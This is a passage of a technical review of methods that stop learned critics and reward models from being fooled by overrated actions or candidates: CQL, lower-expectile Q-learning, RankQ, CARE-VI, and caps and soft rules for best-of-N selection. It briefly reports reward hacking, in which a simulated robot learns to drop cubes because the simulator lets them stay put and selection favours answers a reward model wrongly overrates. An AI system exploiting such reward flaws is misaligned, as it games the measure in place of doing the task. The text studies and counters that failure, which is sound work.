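Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does not depend on disagreement. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual bootstrapped loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The penalty lowers the scores of actions the current policy π proposes and raises those of recorded actions. The constant α sets its strength. If the targets are fixed and the critic can fit every action separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

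$$Q(s,a) = \bar y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where ȳ is the action's average target and π_data is its share of the recorded actions in that state. An action that the policy picks ten times as often as the data contain it loses 9α. One that the policy picks half as often gains 0.5α. CQL therefore changes the ranking as well as the level, in favour of common recorded actions.

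Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the critic's average score for the policy's actions does not exceed their true average value. Individual scores can still be too high, especially for actions that are common in the recorded data. The critic can also rank actions in the wrong order without violating the guarantee. For example, it could give scores of 0.3 and 0.2 to two actions worth 0.4 and 0.9.

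In experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, especially on data that mixed several kinds of behaviour. An engineer who wants the same protection for best-of-N should draw the penalised actions from the generator that will supply the candidates. Otherwise, training may never lower the scores of the outputs that generator tends to produce.

### Lower expectiles for imagined experience

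World models can supply training examples for actions missing from the recorded data, but their errors can make a bad action look good. Park and Lee counter this with lower expectile Q-learning (LEQ). On imagined ten-step trajectories, the critic minimises the expectile loss L_τ(Y − Q(s,a)) with τ below 0.5, so its estimates fall below the average target. Y is a weighted average of targets computed over different numbers of steps. On recorded steps, LEQ uses ordinary squared error.

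Park and Lee tested LEQ on eight AntMaze tasks, where rewards come only at the end of long routes. They also replaced the expectile with a penalty based on how much an ensemble of critics disagreed. The table gives the sum of the eight success rates, so the maximum is 800.

| Source of pessimism | One-step targets | Multi-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectile | 373.5 | 461.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 339.0 | 338.9 |

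With one-step targets, the expectile's advantage is about four percentage points per task, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. Combining the expectile with multi-step targets produced the larger gain. Park and Lee suggest that penalties based on uncertainty estimates are especially harmful in long tasks, where neighbouring states have similar values and small errors easily change the ranking.

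LEQ's lead over earlier world-model methods also has a simpler cause, which is that it gives real data more weight in the loss. When Park and Lee reimplemented the ensemble method with its original settings, it scored 14.0. Reducing the weight of imagined experience from 95 to 25 per cent raised the score to 213.0. A higher discount factor and more imagined steps raised it further, to 285.3.

LEQ requires several trained world models and an exact rule for when an episode ends. When that rule was learned from data, LEQ's total fell from 461.8 to 232.6. Like TQC, the lower expectile marks down actions whose returns vary by chance. It directly affects the level of the scores, and Park and Lee measured success rates rather than the ranking of actions.

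### When pessimism rejects good candidates

Candidate C in the ensemble example lost because the critics' estimates of its value were uncertain, but CQL can reject a good candidate even when the critic has learned its value correctly. Suppose one action makes up 99 per cent of the recorded actions in a state and is worth 0.5, while another makes up the remaining 1 per cent and is worth 0.8. The policy currently picks each half the time, and α is 0.01. The CQL formula then gives the common action a score of 0.505 and the rare one 0.31.

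If the policy then picks the rare action less often, the penalty on that action shrinks. When the policy picks it 31 per cent of the time, the critic scores both actions at about 0.50, although one is worth 0.3 more.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings with random behaviour for two simulated walking robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. This fits the explanation that CQL rejects good but rare actions. However, the larger random share also left less expert behaviour to learn from, which could hurt any method.

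*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) varied the degree of pessimism directly. Its method, STAC, uses one critic that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for its own training target. STAC scores actions by μ − βσ, both in later targets and when training the policy, so a larger β means more pessimism. The table gives final scores for five values of β.

| Task | β = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
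|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Hopping robot | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Spacecraft landing in wind | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

The hopping robot needed strong pessimism to prevent overestimation, but the same setting ruined the spacecraft landing. Özalp found that the critic's estimates tended to exceed the actual returns when β was too low and fall below them when it was too high. An engineer can therefore use measured returns to adjust β, but must do so separately for each task.

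STAC needs only one critic, but on some tasks it also needs dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the networks, to keep training stable. It scored highest on four of nine tasks against two algorithms that use the lower of two critics' estimates. Özalp chose β and the dropout setting for each task by final performance, so the comparison somewhat favours STAC.

The penalty also lowers the critic's scores for risky candidates, because σ includes randomness in outcomes as well as estimation error. In a small navigation task, the straight route through a danger zone was best on average, but the agent went around it more often as β increased. A risky candidate's lower score may therefore reflect the pessimistic target rather than a corrected error.

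### Training on the order of actions

Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, train the critic to order actions instead of lowering every unfamiliar one. Their method adds a loss for pairs in which action a⁺ should beat action a⁻:

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)\big)\Big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when a⁺ scores 2 higher and rises to 2.13 when a⁺ scores 2 lower. This term corrects only the order of the scores, and the usual bootstrapped loss still sets their level.

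RankQ creates the pairs automatically. It takes an action from a successful attempt and generates four worse alternatives: the same action with a little noise, the same action with twice as much noise, a random action, and an action from another situation. The critic should score the original above all four, the slightly noisy version above the noisier one, and the noisier one above the random action. For failed attempts, the critic only has to score the recorded action above a random one.

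Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a vision-language-action model in three simulated tasks. Training started from 200 recorded attempts by the model and continued with 800 new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Original model | CQL, recordings only | CQL, after new attempts | RankQ, recordings only | RankQ, after new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 89.7 | 93.0 |
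| Stacking cubes | 24.0 | 7.8 | 26.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 47.8 | 80.0 |

RankQ's advantage was largest on the two tasks where about 80 per cent of the recordings were failures. CQL favours recorded actions even when they failed, so its training does little to rank better actions above them. On cube stacking, two variants of CQL, one with a smoother penalty and one that used successful attempts differently, stayed near the original success rate. RankQ's specific comparisons therefore seem to matter. Those with actions from other situations seem to matter most, because removing them caused a collapse.

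RankQ also needed less compute than CQL. It scored 4 extra actions per training step instead of 20, and a larger cube-stacking experiment took about 12 hours instead of 20.

RankQ's advantage did not appear on every task. On a pen-turning task for a simulated hand, RankQ succeeded 5 per cent of the time after learning from recordings alone, while Cal-QL, a version of CQL that limits how far scores can fall, succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After further practice, RankQ reached 97 per cent and Cal-QL 99 per cent. On a real robot arm, the best RankQ policy stacked the cubes in 64 of 72 attempts and Cal-QL in 61, a difference that chance could easily explain.

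Choi and Xu also measured how often each critic ranked successful actions above the four artificial kinds of worse action. RankQ did best, as expected, because it had trained on those comparisons, but a generator's real candidates may differ in other ways. RankQ assumes that actions closer to a successful one are better on average, which can fail when there are two good ways to do a task. If the recorded robot passed an obstacle on the left, an equally good route on the right is far from the recorded action and may score badly. RankQ also treats every action in a successful attempt as good, including mistakes the robot recovered from.

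*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) applies the idea to the reasoning steps of language models. A standard ranking loss treats a small difference in value much like a large one, so the paper adds a margin that pushes the scores of correct and incorrect steps further apart. It reports that the standard loss performed worse.

### Separating the choice from the valuation

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) revisits the idea behind double Q-learning. The method samples several actions for the next state when it builds a training target. Two selector critics rank these actions by mean score minus a penalty for disagreement between the two critics, and a third critic, the evaluator, helps choose among the top-ranked actions. The chosen action's value is the lower of the evaluator's score and the selectors' mean score. The method uses this value to adjust the usual target,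 giving it less weight when the critics' evidence is weak or conflicting.

A controlled test by Zou and colleagues shows which part improves the choice. Each action a is a number between −1 and 1 with a true value of 1 − a², so the best action is 0. They gave the two selectors errors of different sizes around a = 0.55 and put the evaluator's error elsewhere. Before they added random noise, the scores were as follows:

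| | a = 0 | a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Selector 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Selector 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Selectors' mean | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Mean minus the gap between selectors | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.70 |

In each of 120 steps, a rule picked one of 64 random actions and estimated its value. When selector 1 both picked the action and estimated its value, it favoured actions near 0.55 and its overestimates accumulated in the targets. When the evaluator estimated the value instead, the bias stayed near zero, but the chosen actions were the same, so the regret did not change. Ranking actions by the selectors' mean estimate minus their disagreement moved the choices much closer to the best action.

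The test favoured that penalty because the selectors' errors differed in size. If both had overrated a = 0.55 by 0.45, they would have given it the same score, 1.15, and still chosen it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement cannot reveal an error that both selectors share. In the full method, all three critics also learn from the same targets, so the evaluator is less independent than in the test.

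CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three algorithms and four simulated robots. Each result comes from only three training runs, and some of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs. Removing the separate evaluation lowered the return by 4.3 per cent on average, and replacing the adaptive, disagreement-based ranking lowered it by 4.4 per cent. Three critics have to score every sampled action, but CARE-VI reached 95 per cent of the standard algorithm's final score sooner in 7 of the 12 cases.

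### Retraining on the candidates the critic selects

Trying the candidates a critic selects provides evidence of where it is wrong, while penalties rely on a guess. An engineer can let the critic choose from many pools of candidates, carry out each choice, record the real outcome and add these examples to the training data.

This finds harmful errors efficiently because selection favours overrated candidates. If 1 per cent of the generator's outputs are poor but outscore everything else, 100 random outputs include about one of them, whereas the top-scoring candidates from 100 pools of 64 include about 47, by Singh's counting argument. The engineer must generate 6,400 candidates but still needs only 100 outcomes, which helps when each outcome requires a robot trial or a human check. The outcomes also have no maximisation bias because they weren't used in the selection.

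Labelling only the winners misses good candidates that the critic underrates, because they don't win. Labelling some random or lower-ranked candidates as well gives the critic a chance to correct those errors. This may take several rounds, since correcting one overrated type of candidate can let another win.

Choi and Xu's experiments provide indirect support. Training on new attempts raised RankQ's success rate from 70.7 to 94.0 per cent on cube stacking and from 47.8 to 80.0 per cent on the spoon task. This training also changed the policy, so the gains don't show how much the critic's ranking improved. Choi and Xu also did not compare the labels from these attempts with an equal number of labels on random candidates.

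Training on new outcomes alone was sometimes not enough. When Choi and Xu dropped the ranking loss before the new attempts began, success on cube stacking fell from 59.7 to 32.8 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. In one of the large AntMaze tasks, dropping the special loss reduced success from 46.7 per cent to 0 for RankQ and from 43.3 per cent to 0 for CQL. In the medium mazes, the same change did no harm, and success reached 97 to 99 per cent. Retraining therefore works better alongside the other protections than in place of them, at least while new data are scarce.

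The outcomes also have to come from the conditions in which the system will work. With more practice in simulation, the cube-stacking robot learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height. This led to good outcomes in simulation because the simulated cube stayed where it landed, but the real cube bounced.

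## Setting the number of candidates and the selection rule

An engineer who cannot retrain the critic can still choose how many candidates it ranks and how closely the system follows its ranking. If the true values are known, the engineer can measure the point at which extra candidates stop helping. If not, the engineer can estimate that point from the scores or limit how much any one score influences the choice.

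### Capping N with labelled data

One labelled pool gives the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to its size. But the highest of several measured accuracies tends to be too high, just like the highest of several scores. Gui and colleagues therefore choose N on one half of the prompts and check it on the other:

1. On the first half, they calculate the tail excess of the top eighth of ranks.
2. If the excess is not negative, they keep the full pool of 32. If it is negative, they cap N at whichever of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the highest accuracy on that half.
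3. On the second half, they compare accuracy at the cap with accuracy at N = 32.
4. They swap the halves and repeat.

Across all 65 pairs of task and reward model in PPE, the cap raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 1.7). Nearly all of this came from the six pairs with a negative excess, where the average gain was 9.2 points. For four of those six, the best N was 1, so most of the benefit came from no longer using the critic.

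Testing whether a cap on the number of candidates helps takes many labelled prompts. On about 500 programming prompts, the cap for Eurus-7B improved the score by 5.9 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.3. With an interval that wide, a gain of 3 points would not have been clearly distinguishable from zero.

The top-eighth test guards against lowering N because of noise, but it can miss a fault that only affects larger pools, as in the earlier crossover example. It is safer to look at the whole accuracy curve and cap N at the peak if accuracy there is clearly higher than at the largest pool. If the curve is still rising at the largest tested N, that N is the cap, because larger pools haven't been tested.

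### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the scores and can stop at a different point for each prompt. As candidates arrive, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones, then puts the fitted means and standard deviations into the crossover formula. Sampling stops once three conditions hold:

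- the pool has at least 32 candidates, because the formula is unreliable for smaller pools
- the lower component has the wider spread
- the estimated crossover is no larger than the current pool.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with a planned pool of 8,192. The "problem cases" are the subset on which selection was known to go wrong.

| Reward model | All, no stopping | All, with stopping | Problem cases, no stopping | Problem cases, with stopping | Sampling saved |
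|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 27.6 |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Skywork, 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 27.9 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32.0 |

The stopping rule mainly saved computation. On the problem cases it roughly doubled accuracy for three of the four reward models, but it often stopped too late. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on those cases was still about 16 per cent at N = 512. With smaller planned pools, the rule sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, for example from 37.9 to 37.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a planned pool of 1,024.

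The fit misleads if incorrect answers have the higher mean score, because the rule then mistakes each group for the other. This happened in 11 per cent of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. The mistake does harm only if the correct answers also have the wider spread, because a larger pool would then eventually have favoured them. Both conditions held in 1.4 per cent of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would reduce this to 0.4 per cent, while still allowing a stop in most of the cases where stopping should help. But this threshold is in raw score units. On MATH answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard deviations of the Allen Institute model's scores are about 1, while those of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model are 7 to 9, so a gap of 1 is about one standard deviation for the first model and at most about a seventh of one for the second.

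A mixture fit finds two components even when there is only one group. If correct answers are so rare that none has appeared yet, both components describe incorrect answers, and stopping then leaves no correct answer to select. The fit may also represent a long tail of very low scores as a wide lower component and wrongly predict a crossover.

Even with perfect labels, 32 scores are too few to estimate the crossover precisely. In the earlier example, the spreads differ by 0.5 and the crossover is about 7. With 16 scores from each group, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.33. Changing the difference by one standard error in either direction moves the estimated crossover to 2 or to about 30 million. A bad fit is also more likely to end the search too soon because the rule checks its conditions repeatedly.

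### Sampling in proportion to the exponential of the score

Soft best-of-N draws one candidate at random and gives higher scores more weight. With a temperature T, candidate i has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

At a temperature near zero, the selection rule almost always picks the candidate with the highest score, and at a very high temperature it picks nearly at random. In this pool, the critic scores three candidates correctly and greatly overrates the fourth.

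| Candidate | True value | Score | Probability at T = 0.1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 24% | 27% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 9% | 22% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2% | 17% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | 65% | 33% |

Taking the highest score selects D, which has a value of 0.10. Soft selection gives 0.33 on average at T = 0.1 and 0.50 at T = 0.5, both below the 0.54 expected from a random pick. If the critic had correctly scored D at 0.10, taking the highest score would have given 0.80, and soft selection would have averaged 0.76 at T = 0.1 and 0.65 at T = 0.5.

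The best rule therefore depends on how often such a fault occurs. If every pool looks like one of these two, T = 0.1 works better than picking the highest-scoring candidate once the critic overrates D in more than 15 per cent of pools. T = 0.5 becomes better above 39 per cent, and a random pick above 75 per cent.

Unlike best-of-N, this rule selects differently if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. Using each candidate's rank u in place of its score avoids the problem. The weights are then exp(λu), and a larger λ means stricter selection. In a large pool, λ = 8 gives an average selected rank of 0.875, the same as best-of-7, and makes no output more than about eight times as likely as it is under the generator. Soft selection by rank from 256 candidates can therefore have much the same effect as generating only seven or eight and taking the best.

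*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* supports this with best-of-Poisson, which draws the pool size at random and then picks the highest-scoring candidate. When the two methods reach the same average score, their KL divergences from the original generator differ by at most 0.007. The PPE results also agree. When Gui and colleagues tuned λ on one half of the prompts, soft selection by rank and the cap both gained 9.2 points on the six pairs with a negative excess. The cap is usually the better choice because it reaches a similar result with fewer candidates.

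HedgeTune, from the same paper as best-of-Poisson, finds the best N or λ from examples with known true values. It converts the scores to ranks and solves for the point where stricter selection stops raising the average true value. For soft selection, this is where

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true value},\,u) = 0$$

among the selected outputs. At a smaller λ, the higher-ranked outputs among those selected are still better on average, so stricter selection helps.

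In one experiment, small reward models with 44 million parameters learned from the preferences of a larger model, whose scores counted as the true reward. A quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong. In cases where the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell as the pool grew, soft selection with the tuned λ stayed at the peak value. In a simulation where the scores were wrong only for the top 5 per cent of answers, soft selection with the tuned λ earned about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

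*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* justifies the search with a theorem that the average true value has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose candidates are worth 1 if their rank lies between 0.5 and 0.8 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The value of best-of-N rises from 0.30 at N = 1 to 0.39 at N = 2, falls to 0.03 near N = 24, and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000. A solver could return 24, the worst pool size in that range, so an engineer should plot the curve before relying on the solver's answer.

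### Limiting the effect of high scores

Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed inference-time pessimism in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as best-of-N with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of how much more likely the selection makes an output. Maximising the average score minus β/2 times this divergence gives each candidate the weight

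$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s_i-\kappa}{\beta}\right)$$

where κ is set so that the weights average 1 over the pool. The rule then draws candidate i with probability w_i/N. For the four candidates above and β = 0.1, κ is 0.67. The probabilities are 33 per cent for A, 8 for B, 0 for C and 58 for the overrated D.

The weights grow in proportion to the score above κ, not exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely (11 times at β = 0.1), however large the pool. Soft selection by raw score at T = 0.1 could make an output up to 22,000 times as likely.

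This limit keeps performance from collapsing when the pool is large, but it applies equally to overrated and excellent candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the method too conservative. They note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments it mostly struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues instead try to detect which individual answers are unfamiliar. Their method, which they call caution, trains a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for each answer. The prediction error tends to be small for familiar kinds of answer and larger for unusual ones. The system then selects the candidate with the highest

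$$\text{score} - \lambda\cdot\text{prediction error}$$

after putting both quantities on a common scale. Computing the error costs about as much as scoring the answer.

The experiments used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project and answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, test it on unfamiliar problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

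| Problem set | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With caution, best N | With caution, N = 512 | Prediction error alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 15.5 per cent on GSM8K, comparing caution at its best N with the reward model alone at N = 512. With 512 candidates in both cases, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. An ideal cap on N would have recovered 7.8 of those points without a new network. When each method uses its best N, caution adds 3.3 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BIG-Bench Hard.

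On the last two problem sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model's ranking made selection worse. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues show a high-scoring wrong answer that caution rejected, probably because it lacked the required answer format. If the grading program also missed some correct answers in unusual formats, avoiding those formats would raise measured accuracy without improving the reasoning.

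A network that predicted the features more accurately made the penalty less effective, because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Predicting the output of a random network, a common way to detect novelty, worked much worse than predicting the reward model's features. In the same test, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9 per cent with the random network's output and 81.0 per cent with the reward model's features.

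The decline that caution corrects may not occur with another generator. With a 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, Yu and colleagues also saw accuracy on GSM8K rise and then fall as the number of candidates grew. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model and problem set but generated the answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they found no clear decline.

### Whether plain best-of-N is suboptimal

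Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can be suboptimal even when N is chosen optimally, whereas Sriraman and Block proved that it is optimal. "Optimal" here means that no other rule with the same access to the generator and critic can guarantee a substantially smaller loss. The results are compatible because the two papers, both co-authored by Block, use different assumptions and measures of success.

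Huang and colleagues assume that the critic's scores have a small average squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and they measure success by the average true reward. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes the squared error but not which candidate wins. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so there may also be no true numerical reward to match. Sriraman and Block therefore assume that the critic ranks most pairs of ordinary outputs correctly. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the selected output is better than one from a comparison generator, with ties counting half.

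A selection rule with a high win rate can still occasionally choose very bad outputs. Suppose almost all of a generator's outputs are worth between 0.49 and 0.51, and a selection rule returns an output worth 0.52 nine times out of ten and one worth 0 otherwise. Its win rate is 90 per cent, but its average value is about 0.47, lower than that of a random output. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that few ranking errors do not guarantee a high average reward. By their measure, however, inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than the regularised form of best-of-N they propose.

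Both sides agree that the number of candidates, N, needs tuning. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are worthless but the critic scores them highest. If scores lie between 0 and 1, these mistakes add at most 0.01 to the average squared error, and the critic misorders only about 2 per cent of pairs because of them. Such a critic can satisfy the assumption that average error is low or the assumption that most pairs are ranked correctly, yet it would almost always select a worthless output if N were large enough.

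There is no dispute about answers that are simply correct or incorrect, because Huang and colleagues also found best-of-N optimal there with the right N. An engineer with labelled data can then cap N, and can do the same when people will judge outputs by comparing them. If a rare, very bad output would do much more harm than a slightly worse one, average true value is the better measure, and a rule that limits the effect of high scores is worth testing against the cap.

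### A worked decision

Suppose a critic chooses among Python programs written by a language model. Unit tests exist for 400 development prompts but not for the prompts the system will receive in use. The engineer samples 64 programs per development prompt, runs the tests and sets half of the prompts aside. Before looking at any results, the engineer decides to use the smallest number of candidates, N, whose accuracy is within 0.02 of the highest. The half not set aside gives these results.

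| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The chosen number of candidates is N = 4. The top eighth of ranks has an excess of about +0.11, so the test Gui and colleagues used would have left N at 64, where selection does slightly worse than a random pick.

On the other 200 prompts, accuracy is 0.61 at N = 4 and 0.52 at both N = 1 (a random pick) and N = 64. The gain of 0.09 over a random pick has a 95 per cent interval from 0.06 to 0.12. The interval for the gain over N = 64 is wider, from 0.03 to 0.15, because each prompt has only one pool of 64. Both intervals exclude zero, so the engineer keeps the cap.

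The selection rule is to take the highest-scoring program. Soft selection by rank from all 64 programs could be about as accurate but would require 16 times as many programs. A penalty on unfamiliar programs would be worth adding only if it clearly outperformed the cap when tested on prompts that the engineer had not used to tune it.

To check the decision later, the engineer writes tests for 200 new prompts from actual use and runs them on all four candidates for each prompt. If the chosen programs beat the average candidate by less than 0.03, the system goes back to generating a single program. If this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.37 across prompts, the standard error of its mean is 0.026. The engineer would then detect a critic that had become useless about seven times in eight, and would wrongly reject one that was still as good as before about once in a hundred.

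A new generator or prompt format cancels the decision immediately, because either can change how well the critic ranks.
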